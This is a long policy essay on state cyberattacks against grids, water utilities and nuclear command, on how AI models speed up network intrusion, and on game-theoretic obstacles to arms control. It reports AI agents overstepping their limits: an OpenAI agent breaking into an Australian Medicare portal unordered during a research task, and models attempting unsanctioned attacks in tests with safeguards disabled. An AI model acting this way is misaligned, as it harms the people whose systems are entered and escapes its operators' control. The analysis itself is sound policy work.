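Poland has since accused Russian hackers of attacking its energy system. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 on targets including a manufacturer, more than 30 wind and solar farms, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The attackers disrupted communications during severe winter weather but did not interrupt electricity or heat, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026). In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had been a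 target that month.

Investigators disagree about which Russian agency carried out the attack. The Polish team linked the attackers to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a group tied to a different agency, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The difference may not matter to a government deciding how to respond, but it would if Moscow had promised restraint and one of its agencies had ignored the promise.

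### American code in Russia's grid

The United States had reportedly been probing Russia's grid since at least 2012. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Washington had also placed potentially crippling code there. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, there was no evidence that the United States had turned off any power.

WTOP's *US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia* (2019) describes the code as partly a warning to Moscow and partly preparation for cyber attacks in a major conflict. Letting the press report that the code existed, but not where it was, could have served both purposes.

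GZERO Media (2019) compared the operation to mining a harbour and thought the leak was probably intentional. The *Times* noted that National Security Council officials had raised no security concerns about the details it planned to publish, which supports this reading. *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the European Union's computer security team, warned that the activity could lead to escalation and retaliation if the report was true.

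President Trump called the story untrue and accused the newspaper of something close to treason. Two officials had told the *Times* they believed nobody had briefed him in any detail about the code. If they were right, the United States was sending Russia a threat that Trump might not have known about. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the report suggested a possible cyber war against Russia and that important parts of the Russian economy were under constant attack from abroad.

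The public evidence for this operation is weaker than that for Volt Typhoon because it comes from unnamed officials rather than an investigation of the networks. Nobody outside the two governments is likely to know whether any code is still there.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

American officials now speak more openly about attacking infrastructure. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Parts of the city lost power, which Trump attributed to "a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed officials later told the *New York Times* that American hackers had cut the power and restored it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek.

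Hackers may not have caused the whole blackout. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites experts who reviewed pictures of physical damage to at least three substations and thought the damage alone could explain the outages. Accounts of the *Times* article differ on how long some neighbourhoods near the captured president's base had no power. SecurityWeek gives up to 36 hours, and SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* gives up to three days. Hackers may have caused a short outage across the city and physical attacks the longer ones near the base.

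*Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that Venezuela's grid had also been failing for years. The raid depended more on disabling air defences, which American forces could have done by jamming or bombing whether or not the power was on.

The effects in Iran are even harder to measure. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers" and had disrupted communications and sensors. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a cyber operation had also reportedly disrupted Iranian air defences before the American bombing of nuclear sites in 2025.

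Iran's internet connectivity fell to about 4% of normal. But most of the drop seems to have come from the Iranian government's own shutdown, and bombs may have damaged some cables, according to *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Caine's statement is therefore the main evidence for what the American operation achieved, and he gave no figures.

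Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, sees an emerging American policy of publicising offensive cyber operations instead of concealing them. A state loses less by publicising an attack afterwards than beforehand, because by then the victim is already looking for the intruder. Publicity may also make American threats against other countries more believable, even if Washington never says which of their networks it can enter.

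### Attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, while the United States was still in conflict with Iran, attackers disrupted US water utilities. The FBI's public warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), cited reports from at least seven states, with effects that included flooding and loss of water pressure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

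More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, but workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Lee, the Dragos executive, couldn't recall another case in which so many targets were hit at once and operations were really affected.

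Officials suspected Iran of the July attacks, but by mid-August the US government had not formally blamed it. A group believed to have links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, according to CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*. Federal agencies had already warned in April that attackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at American water systems, according to EPA (2026).

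CSIS considers the attacks opportunistic because the attackers hit whatever was poorly protected, although they may have had some of their access since January 2025. The attacks are therefore a poor guide to what China could do against carefully chosen targets, but they show that even a weaker country in the middle of a war can probably disrupt services in the United States.

### Are these attacks decisive in war?

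The evidence so far suggests that they aren't. In the three Ukrainian blackouts, the power came back within a day. In 2015, engineers restored it partly by operating equipment by hand, as the workers in Braham later did with their pump.

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) explains such results by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who moves quickly has less time to study a system, and so will probably do less damage or have less control over what happens. A more destructive operation takes longer to prepare, which gives the defender more time to discover it. The paper's case study of the Russia-Ukraine conflict found that cyber operations had been of limited use.

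Other evidence from Ukraine supports this. War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* describes research on the conflict before the full-scale invasion of 2022, which found that each side's military operations provoked more fighting but that cyber operations had no significant correlation with the fighting. The Atlantic Council (2025) judged that Russia's cyber operations after the invasion also fell short of expectations and that Moscow coordinated them badly with its conventional forces, though it still regards Russia as a serious threat.

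Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's pessimistic assessment of cyber operations ignores several key factors. The record also has a large gap, because no major power has yet used years of accumulated access against another in a war. Volt Typhoon has worked slowly, so by Maschmeyer's own reasoning it could hope to do more damage and keep better control than an attacker who had to improvise. It could also strike many utilities at once, and there might not be enough specialists to repair them all quickly.

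A short disruption could also matter more in some wars than in others. On the first night of an attack on Taiwan, six hours without power might delay aircraft or fuel that American commanders needed immediately, although military bases have backup generators. The same outage would make little difference in a war that lasted for years.

Distance gives China another reason to keep hidden access. RUSI's commentary on Venezuela argues that once a military operation has begun, bombing infrastructure is more certain to work than a cyber attack. That was true for Russia in Ukraine and for the United States in Caracas, where both had bombs or missiles within range. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland, and Washington might mistake a long-range missile for a nuclear attack. Hidden access to a Californian port may be China's only practical way to disrupt it without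 that risk.

The case for threatening civilians is weaker. A few hours without electricity seem unlikely to make a country surrender, since Ukraine has kept fighting through much longer blackouts caused by Russian missiles. Americans might be less willing to put up with blackouts to defend Taiwan, because their own country's survival would not be at stake, but the blackouts might also make them angrier and more determined to fight. No case so far shows which reaction is more likely.

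## What AI changes in attacks on command systems and infrastructure

The Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid and Volt Typhoon's intrusions in the United States took skilled people months or years. In tests, AI models can now break through a well-protected company network in less than a day without human help. Some AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) have also broken into real systems that nobody told them to attack. The evidence is much stronger for ordinary networks than for those that carry nuclear orders. AI may also help armed forces find missile launchers and submarines, and it can leave leaders less time to judge an attack.

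### Breaking into networks without human help

Much of the best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. It measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

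Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. They solved nearly all the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

The institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to get through from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, such as those that run power stations and waterworks.

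| Range | What the model attacks | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same network | Kimi K3 (China), July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no deliberate weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 12 of 12 |

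Zero Energy, a cyber range, took five months to build, and the AI Security Institute expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but this one doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, as did GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that it finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

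OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest risk category for cyber attacks. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching the network. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get into one. The test also did not measure whether they could stay hidden for years, which pre-positioning requires. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

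The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. This matters a lot when judging what a criminal could do with the public version, but less for a government, which might get special access from a domestic company or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify.

In July, China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3, was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in web browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

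Such gaps may not last long. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by 4–7 months in cyber tests, down from 6–10 months in 2025. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute cautioned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

Older results now understate what AI can do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half of its participants access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found little measurable help in completing a whole attack. Those models date from 2025. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested models up to February 2026, found that the models got further with more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A government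 can afford to spend far more than $168 on computing power for a target it cares about.

### How states are using it

The first well-documented case came in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic called this a fundamental shift in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

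Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they included a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a hacking-tool workshop run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic said that the people behind such attacks often oversaw them rather than carrying them out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

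Anthropic caught all of these cases on its own service. It can't see how governments use open-weight models on their own computers, so the known cases probably understate how much states use AI. The cases involve spying and theft, and none shows AI cutting off power or entering a nuclear command network.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. The aim was to find software flaws in them, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks* adds that the findings would go into American war plans. China's foreign ministry expressed "serious concerns" and accused the United States of having already pre-positioned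 itself in Chinese infrastructure, MLex reported in *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026).

The Chinese military wants similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of procurement requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests were for AI to use in cyber operations, command, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. They are good evidence of what the military wants, but they don't show that contractors delivered it or that it works.

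### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI could also weaken a second strike by finding the weapons themselves. It can compare satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound recordings far faster than human analysts, and SIPRI expects this to improve the detection, tracking and targeting of nuclear forces. However, no government has published evidence that its AI can continuously follow a rival's mobile launchers or submarines. The United States tracked both with some success during the Cold War without modern AI, so AI would plausibly make tracking cheaper and more constant, though how much is unknown.

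Mobile launchers are hard to target even with accurate recognition software. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 other objects that look similar from space, such as lorries and sheds. Software that recognises 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would find 95 launchers and flag 1,000 other objects. An attacker would have to strike all 1,095 places to hit those 95 launchers, and would still miss the other five.

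A second sensor could cut the false detections from 1,000 to 10 if it was equally accurate, its errors were independent of the first sensor's, and the attacker counted only objects that both flagged. But the correct detections would also fall, to about 90, leaving about ten launchers to retaliate. If the attacker instead counted objects that either sensor flagged, it would miss almost no launchers but have nearly 2,000 false targets.

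The launchers also move. If analysts take 20 minutes to identify a launcher in an image and a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. AI that cut the analysis to one minute would reduce the area to about 940 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. To do better, the attacker would need to keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight.

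The owner of the launchers could build 400 decoys that look the same to the software, which would add 380 false targets in the first example. It could also keep launchers in tunnels, jam the satellites, or move launchers under cloud or at night. Radar can see through cloud and darkness, so an attacker with enough radar satellites would still detect launchers moved that way. The owner could also behave oddly in peacetime so that the attacker's AI learns the wrong patterns.

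Finding submarines is a different problem because the sea blocks light and radio waves, so an attacker depends mostly on sound. AI may pick out a faint engine noise that an analyst would miss, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. A submarine can respond by running more quietly or staying in waters that its own navy protects. AI probably makes existing sensors more useful without removing the need to put many more in the sea.

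Governments may react before anyone knows how well the tracking works. SIPRI warns that a country that fears falling behind might diversify its nuclear forces or adopt a policy of launching on warning of an attack, before it arrives. China can't inspect American tracking software, and if it assumes the software works well, it has reason to build more launchers or prepare to fire its missiles sooner.

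### Less time to judge an attack

AI can sometimes give leaders more time. SIPRI notes that software that processes sensor data faster could detect an attack earlier. Saving three minutes between the first satellite warning and the president's briefing would be a large gain for a president who has less than ten minutes to decide.

Faster warnings help only if they are accurate. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI might have filtered out the error, or it might have presented the false warning as so certain that a tired officer would hesitate to reject it. There have been few nuclear crises, so engineers have few real examples to train or test such a system.

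SIPRI cites several studies and wargames in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, pushed decisions towards escalation or nuclear use. Simulations can't show how a president would treat such advice, but they are a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis. Governments also fear the opposite error, that a system might miss a stealthy attack, and this encourages them to automate more of their warning.

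Attacks through networks leave less time too. An attacker who already had access to a network could always act within minutes, but AI shortens the preparation from months to perhaps hours or days if the network is poorly protected. A country could then begin looking for access after a crisis had started, so an inspection that found no intrusion in a port's computers could be out of date within days.

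This weakens part of Maschmeyer's argument that attackers must trade speed against intensity and control. An AI agent can study a system quickly, and thousands of copies can study different systems at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacks on 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000. A real campaign would cost more and fail more often, but money would no longer limit its size.

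Defenders may have to respond automatically to keep up. Software that disconnects part of a network as soon as it detects an intruder can stop an attack that a human would notice hours later, but it can also cut off something important by mistake. If this happened at a ground station that served both nuclear and conventional forces, leaders would see a nuclear channel go silent without knowing whether an enemy or their own software had done it.

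### Intrusions nobody ordered

AI acts quickly, but its operators lose some control over what it does. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, including a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone, including a government, told it to break in.

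OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier activity after another incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, it emailed a public inbox that the Australian agency checked once a day. The agency told the country's cyber intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and called it unacceptable, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected.

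OpenAI took two months to discover what its own agent had done, and the Australian government did not hear about it for almost another month, even though Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had strong reason to explain itself. Leaders in a nuclear crisis would have to decide in minutes whether a similar intrusion was an accident or an attack.

The Medicare breach was one of several. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute had turned off the software that normally blocks such behaviour, so the public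 version should attempt these attacks less often.

A military agent would raise the same problem with higher stakes. Its commanders might tell it to map a rival's power grid, and it might follow a connection into a military network that also carries nuclear orders. A human operator could make the same mistake, but would be more likely to understand why it mattered. Armed forces could limit the danger by supervising every step, but they would lose much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

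### Does AI help defenders as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The AI Security Institute used AI to search a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real faults in two weeks. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

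Horne's agency nevertheless expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a water company that lets an agent change its pump controls may cause the failure it wants to prevent.

In September, officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

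The balance between attackers and defenders may also change as AI tools improve, even if both sides have equally good tools. Suppose a network has 40 unknown flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If that share is 10%, the attacker has 3.6 usable flaws on average (40 × 0.1 × 0.9). If AI raises the share to 50%, the attacker has 10, and at 90% it has 3.6 again. In this example, better AI helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

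Defenders can catch up only if they install the fixes. A utility that installed only half of them would leave the attacker with about 20 flaws in the 90% case. Large technology companies can update their systems in hours, but a small waterworks may have old equipment, few technical staff and pumps that it can't easily stop. So the United States, China and Russia will probably find each other's local infrastructure easier to attack for some years, even if AI makes the best-run networks safer.

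### Isolated and old command networks

Nuclear command networks differ from anything in the published tests. The most sensitive parts have no connection to the internet, so an attacker can't make thousands of attempts from abroad. Guards and technicians watch them constantly. Some use old or unusual equipment that AI models have had little chance to learn about. These are strong reasons to doubt that a model able to solve Zero Energy could also stop a launch order.

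None of these protections is complete. Stuxnet reached Iran's enrichment machinery even though the controls were not directly connected to the internet, so isolation makes an attack harder to deliver but does not rule it out. Old software is an advantage only while attackers lack a copy. Once spies obtain one, attackers can use AI to search it for flaws for as long as they like, and the defender may have nobody left who can fix it safely. The United States is also replacing much of its old equipment, and newer systems usually contain more software.

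AI that finds obscure software flaws would be most dangerous where several backup channels share the same software. But defenders could use it to find those flaws first, and they can test their own networks openly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a US government review of new AI models considers whether they could break into "the communications networks that control nuclear weapons", but that the review exempts open models. The review is evidence that American officials take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that any model can do this.

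### What the option is worth

For infrastructure, AI makes the option more valuable because lost access becomes easier to replace. In the earlier example, an attacker has access to 50 utilities and loses half of its remaining access each year after announcing a threat. Without new intrusions, it has access to only one or two after five years. If AI agents can break into ten more each year, it has access to about 21. The attacker could then reveal some of its access to make the threat believable, which was hard to do when each intrusion took years of skilled work.

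AI's benefit to attackers is much less certain for nuclear command than for infrastructure. AI may find a flaw that people would have missed, but it doesn't let an attacker rehearse on the live network. A cyberattack on nuclear command would still be useful mainly as a supplement to counterforce strikes, particularly if AI also improves the tracking of launchers. A government can keep investing in this combination without proof that it will work, as long as it thinks the chance of success is worth the money or that a rival may develop it first.

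The three countries have different reasons to hold on to these capabilities. The United States has the strongest models in the published tests and a long commitment to counterforce, so it may want to exploit its lead in AI, although it also has a lot to lose, with thousands of small utilities to protect. AI could help China keep its hidden access to American networks as companies try to remove it. China also has the most reason to fear better tracking of nuclear forces, because its arsenal is the smallest of the three. There is less public evidence about Russia. A suspected Russian group used an American company's model for espionage, which suggests that Moscow can benefit from AI without building the best models. Cheap open models would make that easier.

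## Why each government gains by refusing limits

A government that gives up a weapon loses a capability immediately, while what it gets in return depends on what its rivals do. Giving up AI aimed at nuclear command systems and infrastructure is an especially bad trade, though the two targets differ.

### How the two targets score

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre develop the tests from their 2022 study for CNAS. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". People may find a weapon horrible because it is cruel, because it can't tell soldiers from civilians, or because it upsets the political or military order. The table below adds the study's tests of whether a limit would work.

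A weapon's military value can outweigh horror at its effects. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political usefulness of nuclear arms.

| Test | AI aimed at nuclear command | AI aimed at infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Potentially enormous, but uncertain and mostly useful alongside counterforce | Moderate, but useful in many conflicts |
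| Horror and disruption | Little direct suffering, but gives the victim a reason to launch early | Harms civilians, though so far mostly for hours |
| Clarity | Poor, because nuclear and conventional missions share systems | Poor, because bases and towns share power and water |
| Ability to comply | An AI agent could stray into a command network | An AI agent could stray into a utility |
| Verifiability | Very poor | Poor, though companies find and report some intrusions |
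| Parties needed | Three main rivals | Many, including Iran |

The prospects for limits are slightly better for nuclear command than for critical infrastructure. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have more reason to limit weapons that could start a costly arms race or encourage a first strike, such as missile defences. Attacks on nuclear command carry the same risks. Limits are also easier to agree before armed forces rely on a weapon. There is no public evidence that any country relies on AI to attack nuclear command, whereas China apparently already has access to American utilities and would have to give it up.

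The history of bombing shows how a limit on attacking infrastructure could fail. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. An AI agent that was mapping a naval base and entered a hospital's network by accident could end a promise not to attack infrastructure in the same way. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal had no orders to do so.

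### One round between two rivals

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and attack without knowing the other's choice. "Attack" here includes keeping AI tools and hidden access ready for use. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) gives the usual payoffs for this kind of game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the table lists the American payoff first.

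| | China holds back | China attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If China attacks, the United States gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

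Trusting China would not make restraint the better choice for the United States, and a Chinese promise that Washington fully believed would increase its incentive to attack. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 1 + 4*p* from attacking and 3*p* from restraint. The difference, 1 + *p*, is always positive and is largest when China is certain to hold back.

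*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), applied a similar game to the race for AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but when the game lasted a single round, the United States and China sabotaged each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike strengthened the incentive to compete.

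The answer changes if mutual restraint is worth most. Suppose attacking a restrained rival is worth only 2, because the victim might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and launch. The other payoffs stay the same. The United States now does better by holding back if China does (3 against 2), but still does better by attacking if China attacks (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 50%:

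3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

The worse it is to be the only one to hold back, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back too. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, each side needs to be more than 83% sure. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This is true of the second game, but in the first, no amount of confidence is enough unless a penalty also makes cheating worth less than 3.

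Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma may depend on whether a rule covers having a weapon or using it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds them alone can take something from its rival. Using them against another nuclear power is closer to a stag hunt, because both sides do best if neither uses them.

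A government could probably justify refusing a limit on possessing AI aimed at nuclear command while accepting one on its use. Having the tools costs little and might help in a war, but using them could start a nuclear war. The case for restraint in using AI against critical infrastructure is weaker, particularly once a war has begun.

A formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) helps show who would gain from a mutual cut. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number, ψ, that measures how much the rivalry matters:

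security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Suppose a limit would reduce each side's capability from 10 to 8. A country that makes the cut alone loses 2 in security. If both make it, each country's security changes by 2ψ − 2, where ψ is the weight it gives its rival's capability relative to its own. A government therefore gains from a mutual cut only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that it fears its rival's tools more than it values its own.

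Each government's interest in limits could depend on the target. The United States has thousands of poorly protected utilities, so it might gain from a mutual limit on attacking infrastructure. China has the smallest nuclear arsenal of the three countries and might gain from a limit on attacking nuclear command. In principle, they could trade one limit for the other. But Washington would give up part of its long commitment to counterforce, and Beijing might give up its only practical way to disrupt ports on the American mainland without missiles.

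### Access that disappears when disclosed

Revealing hidden access to a rival's systems can make it useless, as with Canopy Wing, but a country that lists its missiles for scrapping still has them if the talks fail.

Suppose the United States and China each have hidden access to 20 of the other's utilities. To negotiate a mutual withdrawal, each would have to tell the other which utilities it had entered. If China went first, American engineers would start closing off its access, whether or not Washington then disclosed anything. The United States would run the same risk by going first, so neither has a reason to do so.

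Exchanging the lists at the same moment would solve this problem, but either government could still leave routes off its list. China could list five routes it expected to lose soon anyway and keep the other 15. The United States couldn't tell that the list was incomplete, because if it had known about the other 15, it would already have closed them.

A country that discloses its access can also lose more than it agreed to give up. If the access depends on a flaw in widely used software, the software company will fix the flaw for every customer. If the United States disclosed a tool to satisfy China, the tool might then stop working against Russia and Iran as well.

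Lamberth and Scharre cite a more general version of the problem, described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A country has to be open enough to reassure its rival that it is complying, but that openness can reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit. For example, to prove that it had no tools for attacking Chinese nuclear command, US Cyber Command might have to let inspectors examine its computers, where they could also learn about operations against other targets.

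AI makes lost access easier to replace, so a government loses less by disclosing its access, but the concession is also worth less to the other side. If China gave up access to 20 utilities in January and its AI agents had found 20 new routes by June, Washington would have gained five months.

The two governments could ban a whole category, such as hidden access to nuclear command networks, without disclosing what they had. But neither would have evidence that the other had given anything up, so the agreement would depend entirely on checking compliance afterwards.

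### One model for business, defence and attack

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, arguing that asking countries to keep all AI out of their armed forces would be like asking nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the US think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that the same model can do legal work, plan a phishing attack and help with protein design within a day, with no change that an inspector would see.

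The same AI model can serve both attack and defense, which makes it easy to cheat on a limit but also means a country gives up more by complying. Dodge and Hochberg note that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old. An attacker could use such flaws to break in, and a defender has to find them to fix them. A country that gave up the model would lose both abilities.

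Suppose a model of this kind is worth 100 to a country's businesses, 30 to its defenders and 10 to its military hackers. The country would lose all 140 if it accepted a limit on the model itself, which is too much unless the rival's model threatened it with even greater losses. It would lose only 10 by accepting a ban on using the model for attacks, but such a ban would give each side little protection because the other would keep its model and could resume attacks within days.

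Some narrow limits on general technologies have worked. An international agreement bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but does not restrict the power of lasers in general. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far. A similar rule could forbid AI designed to disable nuclear command systems. But an army could use a general hacking agent instead if one were capable of the task, so the rule would prevent less as general agents improve.

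The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) find traditional arms control ill-suited to advanced AI and look for ways to separate military from civilian uses. Separating them would help most where the military use needs something businesses don't, such as a detailed copy of a rival's command network, and least with power companies and telephone networks, which use much of the same software as other businesses.

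### Waiting for better terms

A country that expects to be stronger later has a reason to postpone an agreement. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a newspaper column, reports estimates that American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. It says that US policymakers, whom it doesn't name, want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China will accept a deal for fear of worse terms later. Anthropic has publicly called for a larger lead. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by training on American models' output without permission.

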